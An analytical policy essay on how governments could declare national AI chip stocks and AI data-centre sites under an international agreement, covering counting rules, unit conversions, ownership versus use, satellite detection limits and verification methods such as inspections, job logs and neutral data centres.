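Form G is probably the most useful precedent for AI declarations. States use it to list vaccine plants because the equipment could also be used to make biological weapons. Listing a plant doesn't imply wrongdoing, and owners have mostly got used to it. Commercial data centres are in a similar position, but there are many more of them, so an AI version of the form would need a minimum size to keep the list manageable.

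Form B would suit the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September. Its category of outbreaks that "depart from the normal pattern" is vague, and the two governments have the same problem with AI incidents. A state can also lie about an incident, as the Soviet government did when it gave a false cause for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But the deaths were hard to hide completely, and foreign governments had something definite to ask about. An attack by AI agents on a foreign company would leave similar evidence with the victim.

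Form E would be easy to copy, because most laws are already public. A rival would at least learn from it whether the other government can legally make its AI companies hand over the information in the rest of the declaration.

Form C would not work for AI. Open publication is mildly reassuring in biology, where weapons scientists work in secret. AI companies keep their methods secret from competitors, so secrecy is weak evidence of a state's intentions. A company that publishes a model's weights also gives the capability to everybody, including the rival state's enemies. Form F has no obvious AI version either, because states have made no promise about AI that they could admit to breaking.

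Part of form A depends on knowledge that has no counterpart in AI. When a state declares that an institute studies the Ebola virus, doctors everywhere know roughly how the virus spreads and what share of infected people die, and the virus will be much the same next year. If Arvon declares a model by name, Belmark learns nothing about what the model can do unless someone has tested it, and ten more days of training may change its capabilities.

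## Declaring a national stock of AI chips

Chips are the part of an AI programme most like tanks, because they can be counted and their sales leave records. To declare a national total, a government must decide which types of chip count, pick a date, convert different models to a common unit, decide whose chips to include, and compare the result with production and trade records. Two honest governments could choose differently at each step and declare totals for the same hardware that differ by a factor of several.

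### Which chips count

The simplest way to define which chips a declaration covers is to list their makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. A list like this works for research because nobody has a reason to evade it, but a state could avoid declaring chips by buying them from a maker not on the list or setting up a new one.

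A performance floor is harder to evade, but its level determines which chips are counted. According to Epoch AI's sales table, a floor at a quarter of the H100's computing rate would leave out about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia had sold almost entirely to China by late 2025, and 2.4 million of an older Google chip, the TPU v5e. The H20s alone come to 224,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Chinese customers had legally acquired. A floor at a tenth of the H100's rate would include both models. Since Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under an American export limit, negotiators should expect chip designers to aim just below any floor they set.

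Gaming cards and ordinary processors are harder to cover in a declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis of AI agreements and don't settle whether they could do the same work as AI chips. Gaming cards can run smaller models, and no government could count the ones in people's homes. A workable rule might exempt cards in homes but include any installed in a data centre.

### The date and the moment of counting

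Yearly figures like the Vienna Document's would quickly go out of date for AI chips. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If Arvon's stock grew at that rate, it would be 27% above the declared figure after three months and 61% above it after six. Deliveries are also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips from its supplier Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Quarterly figures would work better, with a separate notice for any very large delivery.

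The parties must also decide when a chip starts to count. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, owned about 520,000 of them at the end of 2025, of which 79,000 did not yet have power. If states counted only running chips, a state could legally keep undeclared chips in a warehouse. Counting chips from delivery would include those in storage and match the suppliers' sales records. The declaration can give the number installed on a separate line.

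The date for which a state declares its stock affects how easily others can check the figure. Nvidia's financial quarters end late in January, April, July and October, and Broadcom's end within about a week of them. A rival could compare a declaration for 31 January with company accounts almost directly, but for 31 December it would have to estimate what each company sold between that date and the end of its quarter.

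### Converting to one unit

Epoch AI's method is to divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic it uses the 16-bit speed. Its sales table implies these rates:

| Chip | Maker | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.35 |
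| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.77 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

If Arvon has 20,000 H100s, 40,000 Ascend 910Bs and 10,000 B300s, its 70,000 chips come to

20,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.35 + 10,000 × 2.5 = 59,000 H100-equivalents.

These speeds are theoretical. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. For running models, where memory matters too, the error can be large. By Epoch AI's separate index of inference performance, a GB300 (the B300 as sold in Nvidia's large server racks) does eight times the work of an H200 when it runs AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), compared with 2.5 times in the table above. But in a test with one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 managed only about half of what the index predicted.

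Arvon could avoid much of this trouble by declaring the number of chips of each model, with the makers' specifications attached, as states do for tanks under the Vienna Document. Belmark could then convert the counts using whatever rates fit its own concerns. If Arvon declared only a total in H100-equivalents, Belmark would have to accept Arvon's conversion rates and couldn't recalculate the total when someone found a better rate.

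### Location, owner or user

Arvon could count the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the computing power its companies use. The three counts can give very different totals.

Counting chips by location is the method most like counting tanks, because inspectors can visit a building and customs officers record what crosses a border. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's estimates, puts about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026 in the United States and less than 10% in China. But a count by location includes hardware that the host country may have no say over.

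Sales contracts and company accounts record who owns AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese customers owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Legal ownership can be complicated, though. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear.

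A rival probably cares most about use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than all Chinese companies combined had legally bought. Use is also the hardest of the three to check, because it can change within a day and the operator holds the records. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

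Suppose an Arvon company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in a third country, Corland, and rents 60,000 of them to a Belmark company. If Arvon declares by location and Belmark by ownership, neither counts any of these chips. If Arvon declares by ownership and Belmark by use, the two declarations add up to 160,000.

The parties could avoid both errors by agreeing to report separately the chips on a state's territory, the chips its companies own abroad, the foreign capacity its companies rent, and the domestic capacity that foreigners rent. Arvon would then report 100,000 chips owned abroad, 60,000 of them rented to Belmark, and Belmark would report 60,000 rented in Corland. The overlap would be visible, and each state could check its figure against the other's.

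### The American rule on rented computing power

This is a practical problem because Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud services, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on such rentals, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia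 and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

The rule attributes computing power to the country where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule adds up linked data centres and covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company. An operator that starts renting to a restricted company after the chips are installed needs authorisation at that point. A declaration could use most of these provisions. For example, an "ultimate parent" test would stop Belmark from leaving out computing power that it rents through a subsidiary in Corland.

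Data centres will also have to collect information about who owns their customers, which a government would need before it could declare use. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, but companies with American headquarters are exempt there if they report every month. So Washington will probably learn more about American companies' chips in those five countries.

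But the rule exists to deny computing power to Chinese companies, so Beijing has a strong reason not to declare what they rent. A list of foreign data centres with Chinese customers would help American officials decide which ones to cut off. Beijing is therefore unlikely to declare rentals honestly unless Washington promises not to use the information for enforcement, and an American administration might find that promise hard to make or keep. Location is less useful to Belmark, but Arvon gives up less by revealing it.

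### Reconciling the figure with production and trade

Bookkeeping for chips can follow the same logic as nuclear inspectors' accounts of uranium. The stock at the end of a period should equal

opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − scrapped chips.

If the sum comes to 720,000 chips and Arvon declares 650,000, Belmark can ask about the missing 70,000.

Belmark can do this only if it has figures that don't come from Arvon. Such figures exist for most advanced chips because so few companies make the chips. TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced processors, and Koopmanschap and Barten list other bottlenecks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet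 lithography machines that print the finest circuits. To hide a large batch of these chips, a state would need matching false records at several companies, most of them abroad. Memory makers' deliveries would also show roughly how many AI chips someone was building.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so a rival might have to find many small ones. They suggest that states first report their chips and let inspectors count them, then use cameras to check that the chips stay put. Eventually, it might be possible to verify the location of new chips by measuring how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret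 key could fake the responses.

Customs records already show discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with smuggling. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. Customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they classify goods in transit, so the gap is a reason to ask questions but not proof of smuggling. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has since said data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give investigators a third set of figures.

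Chips that a state makes and uses at home do not appear in foreign records. Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei's AI chips and warns readers not to take its ranges for them "too literally". For now this gap is small relative to the world total, because Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). But the gap is large relative to China's own total, since Huawei's chips made up about 65% of the legally acquired Chinese stock at the end of 2025.

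A rival can also estimate demand. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up China's chip supplies, including smuggled chips and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen that figure estimated how much computing power China's AI work needs and got 2.8 million. The second analyst said this estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Still, the two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is better evidence than either estimate alone.

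### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much can be learned from public records about who owns AI chips. Of the world's 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", 15.7 million can be traced to a specific company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI doesn't name, and 3.36 million to other owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. In Epoch AI's sales table, Huawei's chips and the Nvidia models made for China add up to about 3.0 million physical chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents. A few older A100s would account for the difference from the paper's 1.12 million. The paper's larger figure is also consistent with H100-equivalents. Five American companies with 71% of 20.2 million would have 14.3 million, and xAI's 550,000 and CoreWeave's 850,000 bring that to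 15.7 million.

The mistake is easy to make because the world's stock was also about 21 million physical chips by late 2025, so the global total looks right in either unit. But the two units give very different totals for China. A Chinese declaration of 3 million chips, compared with an estimate of "1.12 million chips", would look like a sudden admission of nearly 2 million more, even though both figures describe the same hardware.

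The total of 20.2 million is for the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. Epoch AI's sales table gives about 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring that to roughly 33 million in mid-2026. If other owners still held 17% of the total, they would now have about 5.5 million.

Most of these owners are probably not hiding their chips. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national projects in countries such as France and Canada, and the carmaker Tesla, which itself disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has to work from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, whereas a government could require Nvidia to hand over its customer list. Even that list would not show who ends up with the chips that some customers resell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million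 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The 1.12 million does not include these smuggled chips.

### What a missing chip could do

How much an error matters depends on what the missing chips could do. The number of days that *N* H100-equivalents need for a training run of *F* operations is

days = *F* ÷ (*N* × 10<sup>15</sup> × *u* × 86,400),

where *u* is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With *u* at one third, a million H100-equivalents perform 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day.

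| Missing H100-equivalents | Run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 days | 347 days | 9.5 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 days | 35 days | 347 days |
| 1,000,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 35 days |

A state that hid 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in two weeks.

Outside estimates are far too imprecise to reveal 10,000 missing chips. For most chip models and quarters, Epoch AI's high estimate is about twice its low one. Even for CoreWeave, a listed company that publishes its power capacity, the range is 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. If the 55,000 in between were hidden and worked together, they could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in about six days. The range for smuggled chips spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in under four weeks.

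The calculation somewhat overstates what a cheat could do, because hidden chips are likely to be scattered over many buildings, and slow connections between them would probably push *u* below one third. A million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, which is hard to conceal. So if Belmark can see enough of the supply chain, a reconciled chip count can probably reassure it that Arvon isn't secretly doing runs of 10<sup>27</sup>, but the count can't rule out runs of 10<sup>25</sup>.

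This tolerance also shrinks over time. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, two years from now ten thousand hidden chips could do in about three months the work that now takes a million such chips 35 days.

### The totals governments already publish

Some governments publish figures for their computing power, usually in exaFLOPS, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Chinese officials reported a national total of 280 exaFLOPS for the end of 2024, including 90 of "intelligent" computing power, meaning AI hardware. The industry ministry put the AI part at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025.

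A ninefold rise in hardware in six months isn't believable. According to Epoch AI's sales table, the legally acquired Chinese stock grew by about 70% in that time. The most likely explanation is that the declared figures switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and roughly 1,000 trillion on 16-bit ones, so 90 exaFLOPS could mean 1.3 million H100s at 32-bit or 90,000 at 16-bit. If the 788 exaFLOPS figure is 16-bit, it equals 788,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 820,000 in Epoch AI's table for the same date. The match may be partly luck, since the ministry counts hardware in use and Epoch AI counts sales.

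British figures use yet another convention. The government says Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the H100's generation, delivers 21 exaFLOPS of AI performance. That is nearly 4,000 trillion operations a second per chip, a rate each chip reaches only on 8-bit numbers when half of them are zeros it can skip. One exaFLOPS can therefore mean about 15,000 H100s in 32-bit arithmetic, 1,000 in 16-bit arithmetic or 250 by the British method.

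Scope causes as much confusion as arithmetic. All of these figures describe China:

| Source | Date | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | June 2025 | 0.79 million, if 16-bit | AI hardware in use in China |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 1.12 million | Legal purchases and Huawei chips |
| Epoch AI, with smuggling | End of 2025 | about 1.8 million | The same, plus the middle estimate for smuggled chips |
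| ChinaTalk | Undated | 2.7 million | All supplies, including foreign cloud services |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 4.6 million | All supplies, including about 1 million rented abroad |

A year of purchases, smuggled chips and foreign rentals could account for much of the gap of 3.8 million H100-equivalents between the first figure and the last, even if no one lied. The ministry may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, because their owners have good reason not to report them. An American official who compared the two figures might still conclude that Beijing was hiding the difference.

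## Declaring AI data centres as sites

If Arvon declares only a national chip total, Belmark has no particular building to check it against. If Arvon also lists its data centres, Belmark can compare each entry with satellite photographs and see whether the chips at the listed sites add up to the total. States list laboratories and vaccine plants in much the same way under the Biological Weapons Convention. Satellites can show more of a large data centre than of a laboratory, which keeps its equipment indoors, because the data centre produces so much heat that much of its machinery has to stand outside.

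### What a site entry would contain

An entry needs at least a location, an operator, a power capacity, a chip count and a main use. Here is an invented entry for Arvon.

| Item | Arvon's entry | What Belmark can check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Four buildings within 3 km of each other, with coordinates | Nearly all of it, from satellite images |
| Operator | A cloud company that owns the chips and rents half of them to a software developer | Often the owner, seldom the tenant |
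| Power capacity | 50 megawatts for computing equipment, 65 for the whole site | A rough figure, from cooling equipment and permits |
| Chip count | 22,000 Nvidia B200s (55,000 H100-equivalents) | Only an inference from the power capacity |
| Main use | Running commercial models for customers | Almost nothing |

The two states must agree on what counts as a site. For its public catalogue, Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware, are near each other and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. "Near" usually means less than 10 kilometres, but this isn't a firm limit. A declaration would need a firm limit, because a state could otherwise split a campus into several entries that each fall below the minimum size for listing.

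A site's power can also be stated in several ways. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment but 19.6 in total, because cooling and other machinery also need electricity. On average, sites like these draw 60–80% of their capacity. Arvon could therefore truthfully declare the same site as 50 megawatts for computing equipment, 65 megawatts in total, or an average draw of about 45 megawatts.

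Outsiders have already written something close to a site entry for a Chinese data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second raised the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third raised it to 81,000 in August.

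Capacity at Horinger more than quadrupled in just over three months, so a yearly list would have been badly out of date. But twenty months passed between the first land clearing and the first working building. A rival that watches the site therefore has plenty of warning of a new data centre, as it would of a new missile base, and can ask for an explanation if the next declaration omits it.

### What outsiders can see

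According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory in photographs by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculate

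computing power capacity (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a flow of cooling water that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

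Most estimates are rougher than this. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The model once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips.

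Permits help to correct such errors. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number and power of the generators. The generators can often supply the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which companies change. Epoch AI had six sources for the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

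Many countries publish far fewer permits. Arvon could attach its own permits to the declaration, but Belmark would have to consider whether officials had written them for foreign readers.

Estimating the number of chips from power adds more uncertainty. Suppose Belmark estimates from photographs that Arvon's site has 50 megawatts of computing equipment. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be from 36 to 70 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt at xAI's Colossus 2 and about 480 at Horinger, where the chips are less efficient. If Belmark doesn't know which kind of chip Arvon uses, its estimate would range from 17,000 to 82,000 H100-equivalents.

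Once Arvon declares the chip model, and Belmark believes it, the possible number of chips narrows to between 39,000 and 77,000. Arvon's declared 55,000 falls within that range, but the site could also hold another 22,000, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about a week. Only an inspector who counts the chips could rule that out.

Leaving out the chip model can also make a site look more capable than it is. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity but only 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

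### How small a site satellites can find

The claim that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts comes from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published an open-source classifier, a program that learns to identify data centres in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

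The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the experiment doesn't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. A perfect score on the larger sites isn't proof of perfect detection, because a classifier that misses one large site in ten would still find 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the figure rests on a single analysis and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

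A threshold in this range is plausible for physical reasons. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. The site needs tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

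A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents gives off about one megawatt of heat, which air-cooled chillers can handle. These are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses cooling units similar to those on 43% of American commercial buildings, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect it.

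Lowering the size threshold for declared sites increases the number of buildings to examine. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 megawatts. Most of these do ordinary computing, not AI. The estimate for sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low, because the data lacked Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves.

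Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 10-megawatt data centre stands out to its electricity supplier because it draws nearly the same power day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. At one megawatt, big hospitals and cold-storage warehouses look the same as data centres, and at 0.1 megawatts the United States has millions of comparable customers. Belmark would also need the cooperation of Arvon's electricity companies to see the records.

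A minimum size of about 10 megawatts would therefore suit a declaration. The list would stay short, and Belmark could check most of it. Smaller sites would go unreported, however, and one just under the limit could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about five weeks. The limit will also need revising, because the number of H100-equivalents that 10 megawatts can power keeps rising. That number is about 4,800 at Horinger's efficiency and about 11,800 at Colossus 2's.

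These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Concealment lowers the chance of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They say that intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that finding large ones could take only days or weeks. For smaller data centres, they would rely on the host country's authorities working with international inspectors. Their view is an untested judgement, and the treaty they propose depends on finding hidden sites.

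Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 20% chance that Arvon has a hidden site of a given size. If a search would find 90% of hidden sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, finding nothing reduces the chance of one that size to about 2%. If it would find only 5% of sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chance falls only to 19%. These detection rates are invented, but the contrast between them is probably realistic. Chip accounts can help limit how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave only about a million chips without a known owner, so the largest hidden cluster could have roughly that many.

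### How much AI hardware outsiders have located

Epoch AI's catalogue covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put this at about 15% of the world's stock, and Koopmanschap and Barten still used that share in July 2026. By September the catalogue covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the stock. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

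The rise came largely from searching for more sites, so the original 15% was not a limit on what outsiders can find. The missing sites may not be secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on big data centres that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. Companies can also buy estimates from SemiAnalysis, which has a satellite-based model that it doesn't publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

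Coverage is very uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and local permits, which are plentiful in the United States.

If the American and Chinese governments exchanged site lists, the American list would largely repeat what is already public, while the Chinese list would contain much that isn't. American intelligence agencies may know a lot more about Chinese sites than Epoch AI does, but Beijing can't be sure how much. It could reasonably feel that it was giving up more information than it got.

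Lists of sites on American and Chinese territory would also leave out some large AI data centres, such as the fifth-largest by power capacity, which is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, regardless of who uses them.

### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect site list shows only where chips are. An operator can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a model within a day, and photographs of the site would look the same. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site, or how much of it, because rental deals are secret.

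*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need a state's permission from those that don't. Belmark could use satellites, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers without asking Arvon, but only a whistleblower could directly report what the chips compute. To get that information more regularly, Belmark would need Arvon to let someone into its data centres.

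Inspectors are the simplest option. The visits and cameras that Scher and Thiergart recommend could start almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of their paper. Inspectors would confirm the chip count in Arvon's entry, but they couldn't see what the chips were computing.

Operators could also keep logs of every job for later audit. A log is only another statement by the state that wrote it, so MIRI suggests re-running a fraction of the jobs on hardware that both sides trust and comparing the results. If inspectors re-run a share *r* of the jobs, chosen at random, and Arvon has falsified *m* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

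1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>,

provided that a re-run always exposes a false entry. With 2% of jobs re-run, ten false entries would give Arvon away 18% of the time and a hundred would do so 87% of the time. In practice, Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need tests for code and data that someone has designed to fool a re-run.

Re-running can't find a job that Arvon left out of the log. Inspectors could use the power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe to estimate how much work the site did and compare that with the log. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 30 days at full speed. If inspectors estimate from the power readings that the chips ran at a third of full speed, the site should have performed 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the log contains only 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, then 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> seems to be missing,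 or about 40% of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. But the chips may have run at 27% of full speed instead of 33%. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to predict the efficiency and power use of each kind of job precisely, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's power use and network traffic without seeing the content of its work. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so inspectors who have watched some sample jobs could learn which patterns come from legitimate work. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a state trying to defeat them.

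*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the most ambitious proposal. It describes a neutral data centre that both governments inspect and monitor, preferably in a country allied with neither. The proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Anyone who later receives a file can recompute its string to confirm that the file is the same one, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

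Arvon's data centres would produce commitments for the code, data and models they used. Arvon would later send the files to the neutral site, where software would check them against the commitments and then run Belmark's tests. Both governments would receive the results, but Belmark would never see Arvon's model and Arvon would never see Belmark's secret tests. Nothing could normally enter or leave the building unless both agreed.

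If the software gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at the files. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors report only a yes or no on each question. Afterwards, they might be barred for several years from working for any state or leading AI company. In the most extreme version, they would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

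| Method | What it could show | What the host gives away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Number and type of chips | Layout, security and perhaps customers | Can't see what the chips compute |
| Activity logs | Which jobs the operator says it ran | Scale and timing of the work | The operator writes them |
| Re-running some jobs | Whether logged jobs are genuine | Code and data, unless both sides trust the hardware | Misses jobs left out of the log |
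| Power and network measurements | Whether work is missing, and roughly what kind it was | Little about the content | Hard to make reliable against a cheat |
| Neutral data centre | Whether models and data pass agreed tests | Only the results, if security holds | Depends on unsolved security problems |

Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral centre could begin right away and that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort. But they admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher of MIRI and Miles Brundage, who worked with Baker, are also authors of the Oxford report.

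Most of these proposals are for agreements that forbid something, such as training above a certain size, whereas a declaration without limits has no forbidden use to detect. The line about main use in Arvon's entry will probably remain a claim that Belmark cannot verify, and Belmark should treat it as one. An occasional visit to count chips would burden Arvon much less and would settle the item that photographs leave most uncertain.

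### Is a site list a target list?

The most serious objection to declaring sites is that Arvon would be giving Belmark a list of targets for air strikes, spying and hacking. AI hardware is concentrated enough for this to matter. The five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's data together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's stock.

One reply is that rivals already know about the largest sites. Anyone can look up Horinger's owner, chips, power capacity and satellite pictures, and a foreign intelligence agency can probably find out more. If satellites can already find sites above 10 megawatts, declaring their coordinates reveals little. This argument is much weaker for small sites, which is another reason to leave them off the list or declare them only as a regional total.

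New START is a partial precedent for declaring data centres. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia told each other which missiles were at which base, even though each was the other's most likely target. But both also had submarines at sea that could strike back after an attack, while a state that loses its data centres has no hidden reserve of that kind.

The use of a site may be more sensitive than its location. If Belmark already knows where Arvon's forty large data centres are, it gains little from a list of coordinates but a lot from learning which one trains Arvon's best model. Arvon could reduce the danger by describing uses only in broad categories, or by giving one national breakdown instead of a use for each site. Belmark would lose little reassurance, because it can't check the declared uses from outside.

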